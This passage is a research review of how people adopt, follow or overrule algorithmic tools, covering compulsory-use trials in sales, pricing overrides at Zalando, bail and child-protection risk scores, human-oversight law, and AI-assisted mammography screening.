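In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu, Sun and Zhang describe an experiment at a Chinese company that sells online lessons for children. Its salespeople book a trial class for each prospective student and choose the teacher. They could let an algorithm choose instead, but they did so for only about 20% of prospective students, often those less likely to buy.

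In mid-2019, the company randomly divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the algorithm for every lead, one could not use it, and one could choose as before. Cao, Hu and colleagues' online *Appendices for "How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption"* shows that the free-choice group saw a list of available teachers and could either book one or let the algorithm do it. The compulsory group saw no list. They could set search filters but had to accept whichever teacher the algorithm picked, so the experiment combined compulsory use with binding output.

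| | Compulsory use | Free choice | No algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salespeople at the start | 59 | 59 | 53 |
| Leads booked with the algorithm before the trial | 21.3% | 21.5% | 18.1% |
| Conversion rate before the trial, compared with free choice | +0.15 points | – | −0.24 points |
| Salespeople remaining after the trial | 48 | 47 | 46 |

The conversion rate is the share of bookings that led to a purchase within 17 days. A confidentiality agreement kept the researchers from publishing the rates, so they report only differences. During the trial, compulsory use raised the conversion rate by an estimated 0.28 percentage points compared with free choice, after adjustment for the date, the salesperson and the type of lead. The standard error was 0.51 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.3. If one booking in ten normally led to a purchase,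 a loss of 0.7 points would mean 7% fewer sales.

That comparison leaves out the group without the algorithm. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, which includes an interview with Cao, the algorithm had a similar conversion rate to people choosing teachers themselves and significantly reduced their manual work. Its benefit was therefore mainly saved effort.

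After the three weeks, everyone could choose again. Over the following month, the trial raised voluntary use in the compulsory group by 15.8 percentage points. That would take them from 21% to about 37% of leads, so they still booked most classes by hand. Individual changes within the group ranged from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 85.

The extra use did not detectably improve later performance on the measures for which Cao and colleagues report a power calculation. They estimate that the experiment had at least an 85% chance of detecting a 5% change.

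### How selective use makes a tool look bad

Sun's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* (Imperial College London) describes a vicious cycle in which employees doubt a new tool and try it only on unimportant work. Its results then look poor, which confirms their doubts.

Those results can be very misleading. Suppose strong leads buy 20% of the time and weak leads 5%, whoever chooses the teacher. A salesperson has 50 of each and gives the algorithm mostly weak ones.

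| | Strong leads | Weak leads | Expected sales | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 8.0% |
| By hand | 46 | 34 | 10.9 | 13.6% |

The algorithm looks much worse than the salesperson, although it is exactly as good. If it handled all 100 leads, its conversion rate would be 12.5%, the same as the salesperson's overall rate before. The salesperson could in principle compare results on weak leads only, but 20 bookings and one or two sales are far too few for a reliable comparison.

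The appendix provides little evidence that poor results reinforced the salespeople's doubts. Before the trial, the conversion rate of a person's algorithmic bookings in one day or week did not predict how much they used the algorithm the next day or week. Cao and colleagues interpret this as a lack of learning. If they are right, the doubts may have lasted because the salespeople weren't paying attention to the algorithm's results.

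### Learning or habit

Cao and colleagues argue that learning influenced later use of the algorithm more than any habit formed by clicking the same button for three weeks. Their evidence is that, in the compulsory group, people whose conversion rates rose more during the trial used the algorithm more afterwards. There was no such pattern in the free-choice group.

The compulsory group also used the algorithm on more high-quality leads after the trial. This fits the learning explanation, since they had seen how it performed on such leads. But it is weaker evidence against habit, because they could also have got used to relying on the algorithm after three weeks of using it on every lead.

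Luck may have strongly influenced what people learned. Salespeople in the compulsory group averaged about 70 bookings each during the trial, so one extra sale raised a person's conversion rate by 1.4 points. Changes in conversion rates had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, or about two sales. A salesperson who happened to get two eager families could have concluded that the algorithm worked well.

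Conversion rates also rose across the company at the time. They rose by an average of 1.64 points in the compulsory group and 1.56 points in the free-choice group, so compulsory use accounted for hardly any of the rise. But someone in the compulsory group who compared their own results before and during the trial could easily have credited the algorithm with all of it. If sales had been falling everywhere, the same person might have concluded that the algorithm was harmful.

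An employer could reduce this risk by giving staff pooled results for similar leads. Cao recommends showing them improvements openly. The experiment had no group that received these results but wasn't required to use the algorithm, so it doesn't show whether use needed to be compulsory.

### When overruling an algorithm pays

The salespeople in the compulsory group couldn't overrule the algorithm. Other companies have tested letting staff overrule algorithms, and the results depend on which decisions the staff change.

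In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha describe an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants, the staff who manage its products, could override a data-driven tool. They found that overrides lowered profits by 5.77% overall. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

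This is probably because the tool has little sales history to learn from when a product is new, while a merchant may know that a popular car model is reaching the age at which a certain part wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history already reflects most of what the merchant knows. The retailer could therefore let merchants override the tool on growing products and require them to follow it on the others.

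Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested a more precise way to choose which overrides to allow. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and managers can lower them further. Managers know about fashion trends that the algorithm can't detect, but they set the same discount in every country, even where demand differs.

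Before each override takes effect, software can compare the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. In one experiment, Zalando blocked a random selection of the overrides that ranked in the bottom half on this measure for 15 days. In another, it blocked overrides of any rank on a random selection of products for 13 days. The managers in the first experiment didn't know it was taking place.

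| Effect of blocking overrides | Lowest-ranked half | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number of items sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

(The figures cover only products that managers wanted to discount.)

The 237% rise is so large partly because these products earned little at the managers' prices. When Huelden and colleagues split the products into two groups by rank, one group lost money without the block.

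Blocking every override had no clear effect on profit because good and bad overrides offset each other. Among the higher-ranked half of overrides, blocking reduced profit, so the managers' discounts had been worth making. Among the lower-ranked half, blocking seemed to raise profit, but this effect was not statistically significant. Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block the overrides that its software predicts will do badly and allow the rest. This is similar to selective automation, except that the software evaluates the person's proposed change and not just the case.

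Two weeks may be too short to judge a discount on clothes. Managers sometimes cut prices because they expect to be left with too much stock. If Zalando blocks the discount, it earns more on each coat it sells now, but may have to sell the remaining coats at a greater loss in spring. The experiments would then understate the value of the managers' overrides.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found a clearer benefit from human discretion. They randomly assigned analysts in Peru's environmental enforcement agency to receive lists of cases from either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm. They also gave some cases automatically suggested completion dates, which raised timely completion by about four points.

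### Bankers with the final say

People can also overrule an AI often without changing accuracy much. In Yang, Bauer and colleagues' *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), 27 bankers at a large German savings bank advised on whether to invest in personal loans. Each banker assessed ten loans, saw the AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default, and gave a final recommendation. The bankers and the AI had the same seven facts about each loan. Each banker earned ten euros if one of their recommendations, chosen at random, proved right.

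The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time. On average, they were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23). Because the experiment included so few bankers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about eight points worse than the AI to about two points better.

Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever the banker and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 30 out of 100 recommendations. A three-point gap in accuracy means that the bankers were right on about 13 or 14 of those and the AI on 16 or 17. Neither the bankers nor the AI therefore did much better than chance on these loans.

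Yang and colleagues then gave the bank's customers money to invest and advice on investing it. Customers followed the advice more closely when they learned it came from a banker working with an AI than when it came from an AI alone, especially on riskier loans. This left them better off financially. They followed the advice just as closely when the researchers attributed it to a banker without mentioning the AI.

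A follow-up online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice without persuading them that it was more accurate. So a bank might have a good reason to give staff the final say even if they don't make the advice more accurate. The same comfort would make customers more likely to follow bad advice. In this experiment, seven of the ten recommendations customers saw were right, whether they came from the AI or from the bankers working with it.

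### Optional advice that staff ignore

Workers who are allowed to overrule an algorithm can end up not using it. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, developed an algorithm that chose each week which drinks to stock in vending machines, using estimates updated from the latest sales. In simulations it increased revenue. When Kawaguchi tested it with a Japanese company, revenue did not rise, because workers mostly didn't follow its advice, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023).

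The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales. But according to an earlier summary, HKUST (2022), they said they ignored the algorithm mainly because following it meant extra work. The workers have to change what a machine sells themselves, which takes effort. At the online education company, by contrast, the algorithm saved work. A tool can therefore fail even when staff believe its advice, if they expect the gain to be too small to justify the effort.

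High-performing workers were especially likely to ignore the algorithm. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. This made workers somewhat more willing to follow the algorithm, and high performers became more likely than others to follow it. In laboratory experiments, people also accepted an algorithm more readily when they could adjust its output. Kawaguchi's workers instead influenced the algorithm's input, so it could still correct their predictions as sales data came in.

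When workers did adopt the algorithm's advice, they avoided using it on high-traffic machines, where the stakes were highest. The salespeople had similarly kept their best leads for themselves. A company that evaluated the algorithm only on the machines where workers used it would learn little about how it performs on the busiest ones.

Optional advice can still produce large gains when it is easy to use. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents who received AI-suggested replies during chats and could ignore them. Agents with access to the suggestions resolved about 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work declined slightly.

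Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. But agents chose how closely to follow them, so this doesn't show that forcing the others to comply would have produced the same gains. An experienced agent who ignores most suggestions may already know better replies.

### Company-wide mandates

An employer that requires staff to use a general-purpose chatbot has a harder task than the online education company did, because someone has to define how much use is enough, and staff can meet that definition without getting any work done. At the education company, a salesperson had used the matching algorithm once the algorithm booked a teacher.

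Gong, Li and Pu (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, describe a Chinese medical-device firm with nearly 9,000 employees. The firm had built an AI assistant that could write market research reports and draft emails to customers abroad. Its drafts reportedly raised the email reply rate from 30% to 55%, but most employees hardly used it.

On 31 March 2025, the chief executive's office ordered all staff outside production to make at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who made fewer than 180 would get a formal warning the first time and a 200-yuan fine if it happened again. *When Less Is More* (2026), a longer study of the same mandate, reports that many people who had never used the assistant tried it after the order. But a large share of employees made exactly 200 queries, and many made them in the last days of the month. Gong and colleagues take this late rush as a sign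 that people were filling a quota rather than using the assistant for ongoing work.

In July, after complaints about the time this took, the firm lowered the target to 100. Employees now clustered at exactly 100 and made fewer queries in total, but they repeated themselves less and asked more about their work. The rush at the end of the month also eased.

Sales staff who made more queries in total sold less, while those who made more work-related queries sold more. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower sales to time wasted on meeting the quota. People with poor sales may also have made more pointless queries because they were more afraid of a warning, or good salespeople may have had more real questions to ask. Either way, a manager who ranked staff by total queries would have rewarded some of the weakest sellers.

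Some other employers have used similar targets, requiring staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). A programmer can meet a token quota by having an AI agent do useless work.

Some companies have since moved away from rewarding AI use for its own sake. Amazon told engineers to stop "tokenmaxxing", or using AI heavily to look productive, according to *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive* (Tom's Hardware). *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (Irish Times, 2026) attributes the wider change to rising costs. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for the time it saves them, according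 to Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026).

Employers can also dictate how staff use AI. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) had pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap write a one-page plan with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Some pairs could work as they liked, while others had to discuss the plan in an online meeting and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to use this method produced fewer and worse documents.

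That result is hard to interpret because all the pairs with the required method worked in the afternoon and all the others in the morning. Many participants also couldn't carry out the instructions. Of the 165 people the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot together as intended. So the experiment is better evidence that people can fail to carry out a prescribed routine than that the routine itself was bad.

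### Encouragement without a quota

Employers can greatly increase chatbot use without making it compulsory. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024 across 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development. They compared workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots with similar workers in the same occupation whose employers did not.

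| | Not encouraged | Encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot for work | 47% | 83% |
| Use one daily | 8% | 21% |
| Gap in use between men and women | 11.9 points | 5 points |

Employers weren't randomly assigned to encourage their staff, and those that did were somewhat younger and more productive. But the results held when Humlum and Vestergaard adjusted for such differences and for workers' tasks. Workers whose employers encouraged them also reported 10 to 40% greater benefits, such as saved time and better work.

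Measured outcomes changed far less than use. Users estimated that chatbots saved them an average of 2.8% of their working time, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Using tax records, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. Workers could still have used the saved time to do more or better work for the same pay. But a company that reported only the rise in use from 47% to 83% would give a very misleading picture of its gains. The survey also covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than current AI agents.

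### From a short trial to a permanent rule

The experiment by Cao and colleagues is good evidence that a short period of compulsory use can increase voluntary use afterwards. The 15.8-point rise came from people who were free to return to booking by hand, so it reflects something about what they thought of the algorithm. Under a permanent rule, there would be no later period of voluntary use, and use would be 100% whether people liked the algorithm or not.

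Like selective automation, a permanent rule removes the human decisions needed to judge the tool, unless the employer leaves a small random sample of leads for people to decide. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the salespeople would also get out of practice, in their case at choosing teachers.

Three weeks is also too short to reveal some harms, such as complacency that may develop only after the tool has worked well for months. The salespeople in the compulsory group also had no list of teachers to check the tool's choices against. Being unable to overrule the tool would matter much more in a hospital, where a bad decision can kill someone, than in the trial, where a poor match probably lost the company a sale.

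Staff turnover limits how long a company benefits from a single trial. Of the 171 salespeople, 30 had left by the end of the three weeks, and departures did not differ significantly between the groups. If people kept leaving at close to that rate, most of the sales force would soon be people who had never taken part, and the company would have to repeat the trial for new staff.

If people respond to results, as the learning explanation holds, a three-week compulsory trial of a tool that performs worse than they do should make them use it less, and rightly so. CUHK Business School therefore recommends mandates only where the results are "visibly rewarding". An employer that doesn't yet know whether its tool is any good still has a reason to run a compulsory trial, because sceptical staff who use the tool selectively won't test it fairly. But the employer has to be willing to drop the requirement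 if the tool does badly.

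## Risk scores in courts and child protection

Many courts and child-protection agencies require officials to look at a risk score before jailing a defendant or investigating a family, and some tie a default decision to certain scores. Officials can usually override both the score and the default, so these settings show how people respond to advice they must look at but can reject. The quality of their decisions is harder to measure than the effect of a tool that an employer tests on its staff, where sales or profits can be compared afterwards.

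Most of the court studies concern bail in the United States. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and may require a payment first, known as cash bail. A risk score estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Many scores are far simpler than the AI that reads scans. For example, over 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

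### Outcomes that nobody can see

When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe what that person would have done if released. If an algorithm would have released the person, the court's records therefore can't show whether the judge or the algorithm was right. Testing the algorithm only on released defendants, whose later conduct can be observed, could make it look better than it is, because judges may have detained the riskiest people for reasons that aren't in the data.

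Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Suppose an algorithm would release everyone in a group with low scores. When judges release 80% of that group, 11% of those released get into trouble, and when judges release 90%, 13% do. Extending this trend to 100% suggests that 15% would get into trouble if the whole group were released. This extrapolation is the weakest step, because no judge in the example released everyone.

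Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences between lenient and strict judges in New York City to estimate what an algorithm could achieve. In their simulations, it could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures assume that the algorithm decides who goes to jail. Judges who see a score but make the decision themselves may decide quite differently. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

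### Kentucky's recommended default

In June 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a defendant's risk level when setting bail, and recommended that they demand no money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new offences also increased, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

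Predictions and recommendations usually come together, but Albright used the same change to separate them. Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before June 2011, and the state calculated them the same way afterwards. The recommendation was new, and it applied only below the cut-off for high risk. Albright could therefore compare how bail decisions changed on either side of that cut-off.

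Decisions to demand no money rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase might have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required their use. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% for defendants just below the cut-off. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, although judges could hardly have learned anything new from the risk level.

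Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation bears only part of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same effect in theory. The data fit this explanation but don't measure blame directly. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a contested re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal shortly after the vote. Public scrutiny made judges follow the advice more, but misconduct by released defendants changed little, so their decisions were not noticeably better.

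Mistaken recommendations can still affect judges. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines that officials had miscalculated. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low changed the sentences that judges gave, though the judges resisted some of these errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that, for violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low than ones that were mistakenly high.

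Judges don't always follow the recommendations they receive. Judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, a law review article. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research which found that judges overrode scores of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced.

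### Virginia's judges and their other aims

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which lengthened prison stays for violent offenders. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, the state adopted risk assessment to make room by keeping more nonviolent offenders out of prison.

Judges did respond to the scores. In an early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable reduction in imprisonment.

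Stevenson and Doleac think judges departed from the recommendations partly because they had aims other than preventing crime. Young defendants tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence than the score suggests may still agree with the prediction, so researchers who count that sentence as an error are assuming that preventing crime is the judge's only goal.

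### How many judges improve on the algorithm

Bail offers a cleaner test of overrides because the law gives judges a narrower aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear or be arrested again. Judges receive two scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and a report with details the algorithm doesn't use. Pretrial release rates fall by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changes from release to detention. Even so, judges override about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

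Some judges are more lenient than the algorithm's designers, so they release more people and see more misconduct, even if they are excellent at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants out of 100 and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have done so, the judge's choice of whom to release led to two extra cases. The researchers used the as-if-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been among the defendants the algorithm would have released.

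On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The 10% who beat the algorithm had similar experience and politics to the others and were no more lenient, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, but they seem to have made better use of the information it lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for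 a serious violent crime, becoming much more likely to detain other low-risk defendants.

These estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases. Without it, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated the line to full release in different ways, counted only certain kinds of misconduct, or analyzed groups of defendants separately.

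Software at the fashion retailer Zalando could partly predict which overrides were worth allowing. The bail results suggest that a court could also choose which judges may override. But identifying the best judges takes many cases, and judges who know that their right to override depends on misconduct figures might detain more people to keep that right. The court would therefore have to adjust for release rates, as the researchers did.

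The city's procedure also gives judges little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decide before the hearing, based on the report. The hearing lasts less than five minutes, and judges usually ask the defendant no questions. Judges who spoke to defendants before deciding might have more to add.

### A trial with and without the score

The first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the score and its recommendation in a random half of cases. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour. It found weak evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

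*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) then compared the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone, using interim data on 1,891 cases. The table compares the judge's decisions with the score's recommendations, including recommendations the judge didn't see.

| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release without cash bail | 54.1% | 57.3% |
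| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the score favoured cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points. It hardly changed the use of cash bail, which was imposed in 25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it. Always following the score would have led to cash bail in about 36% of cases.

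Random assignment lets researchers compare the judge's errors with and without the score, even though nobody knows what defendants given cash bail would have done if released without having to pay. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 defendants would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases 600 of those 800 without the score and 620 with it, needless cash bail falls from 200 cases to 180. The researchers can't observe the 800, but the difference is 20 whatever that number is, because both groups contain a similar mix of people.

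The score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The accuracy of the score alone is harder to estimate, because the trial had no group in which the score decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues had to calculate a range from the best to the worst possible outcome for defendants whom the score would have released but the judge didn't. Even so, they showed that the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same facts.

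Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad a needless demand for bail is compared with a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge alone is clearly preferable once a needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these values, it is unclear from the data which is better, and the score was not clearly preferable at any value the researchers tested.

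Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Dane County score was stricter than the judge. A version that recommended cash bail less often might have compared better. Grimon and Mills (2025) also note in *Better Together?* that the trial covered only one judge. That judge may have been one of the better ones.

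### Faulty scores at a child-protection hotline

Child-protection agencies face a similar decision when someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. They don't have enough staff to investigate every report, so they have to choose which ones to "screen in" for a visit.

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses administrative records to estimate each child's risk of entering foster care and of being the subject of another report, on a scale from 1 to 20. Staff see the highest score for any child in the report. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and the hotline worker needs a supervisor's approval not to. This default is stricter than Kentucky's recommendation because the worker can't override it alone.

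The county later discovered that a technical fault had been producing some wrong scores. Database queries had incorrectly returned zeros for certain facts about families. The county could recalculate the correct scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how staff had responded to the wrong ones in real cases, without having to plant errors.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had clearly changed when the tool was introduced, so this wasn't just the pattern that would appear if they ignored it completely. They had heard the allegation and could look up the family's records, which gave them other information to weigh against a misleading score.

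The result doesn't show that staff recognised the fault. They may have let a worrying call outweigh a low score. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would handle an extreme error.

### Trials with social workers

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in another US county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams had the option of looking up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove a child from home within two years. They looked it up in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

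An agency's own records are a poor measure of whether it made the right choice, because it may never hear about harm to children it didn't visit. Grimon and Mills therefore used statewide hospital records. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although teams investigated the same share of reports overall with or without it. A broader index of harm improved by 0.05 standard deviations.

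The teams with access to the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it, so they didn't achieve this by following the score. Suppose two families both score 18. One has a long record but is already getting help, and in the other a violent partner has just moved in. A visit would probably do more good in the second family. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to changes of this kind, and the benefits were largest in complicated cases.

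Access to the score also reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, whom teams without the score had investigated at unusually high rates. Gaps in harm between groups of children narrowed too, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, and that requiring them to investigate every family above a threshold would not have improved outcomes. Both results are calculated, because the law and practical obstacles ruled out a trial group in which the algorithm decided. The trial still provides unusually direct evidence that optional advice can improve decisions when people have relevant information of their own.

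*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a second trial, in which supervisors received the score along with the usual records. It covered 4,752 reports in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave their families more services, while little changed for the other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. Part of the fall may be because children who have left home can no longer be harmed there, which is a benefit only if the removal was justified.

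Social workers may have gained more from scores than judges did because the two groups work differently. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams discussed each family, and the score summarized records that would have taken time to search. The bail judges generally decided from a short report that already listed the facts behind the score, so the score saved them little searching. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

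### Laws that require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI it classes as high-risk, including systems that help judges apply the law to a case. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

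*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies assume. Officials often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes and introduce new ones when they overrule it. Green also argued that human oversight gives false reassurance, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when the tool goes wrong.

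The bail results support the first objection, since most judges' overrides led to worse results. Knowing about the problem may not be enough either, as students in the 1999 flight simulator experiment knew their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

Removing the person can make decisions worse. Following the Dane County score would have meant cash bail for many more people for whom it was unnecessary, and Allegheny's staff were more likely to depart from a score when it was wrong. Oversight also has purposes other than accuracy. For example, it lets a defendant appeal to someone who can consider circumstances that the score leaves out.

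Green's proposal doesn't require removing the person, however. Before the public could approve the tool, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works. An agency could offer evidence like Grimon and Mills's trial. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch, but an agency could measure how well its staff catch them by recalculating a sample of scores and checking whether staff depart from the wrong ones more often than the right ones.

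## Trials and hospital records of AI in medical practice

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but they do not show whether patients do better or worse overall when their doctors work with AI. Trials and hospital records cover real patients and the errors AI makes in practice, though the correct diagnosis is often harder to establish.

### Computer-aided detection

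Long before modern AI, radiologists screening for breast cancer used computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for them to check. US regulators approved it in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*, and within about ten years American radiologists were using it on most screening mammograms.

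Laboratory tests had suggested that computer-aided detection software would find more cancers. In one from 2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 scans, 31 of them from women whose cancers had gone undetected at screening. The radiologists caught 42.1% of the cancers with the software and 32.2% without it. They also would have recalled more of the healthy women for further tests, 23.9% with the software and 16.9% without it.

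Few women who attend screening have cancer, so the increase in needless recalls matters more than it seems to. If both changes held for 1,000 women, six of whom had cancer, the software would find 0.6 more cancers and lead to about 70 more needless recalls. The software had marked something on 73 of the 89 scans without cancer, so radiologists had to dismiss its marks on most of the scans they read.

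In everyday use, even the gain in detection disappeared. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 US mammograms read with or without the software. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and they cleared healthy women about equally often. Clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that didn't, but radiologists who read mammograms both with and without it also caught fewer cancers when they used it. They may have searched less carefully where the software had marked nothing.

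### The Swedish screening trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that need only one reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers.

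The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans with scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the scan first and turn the marks on only at the end. The trial therefore combined automatic display of the score with a form of answer-first for the marks.

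*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
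| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
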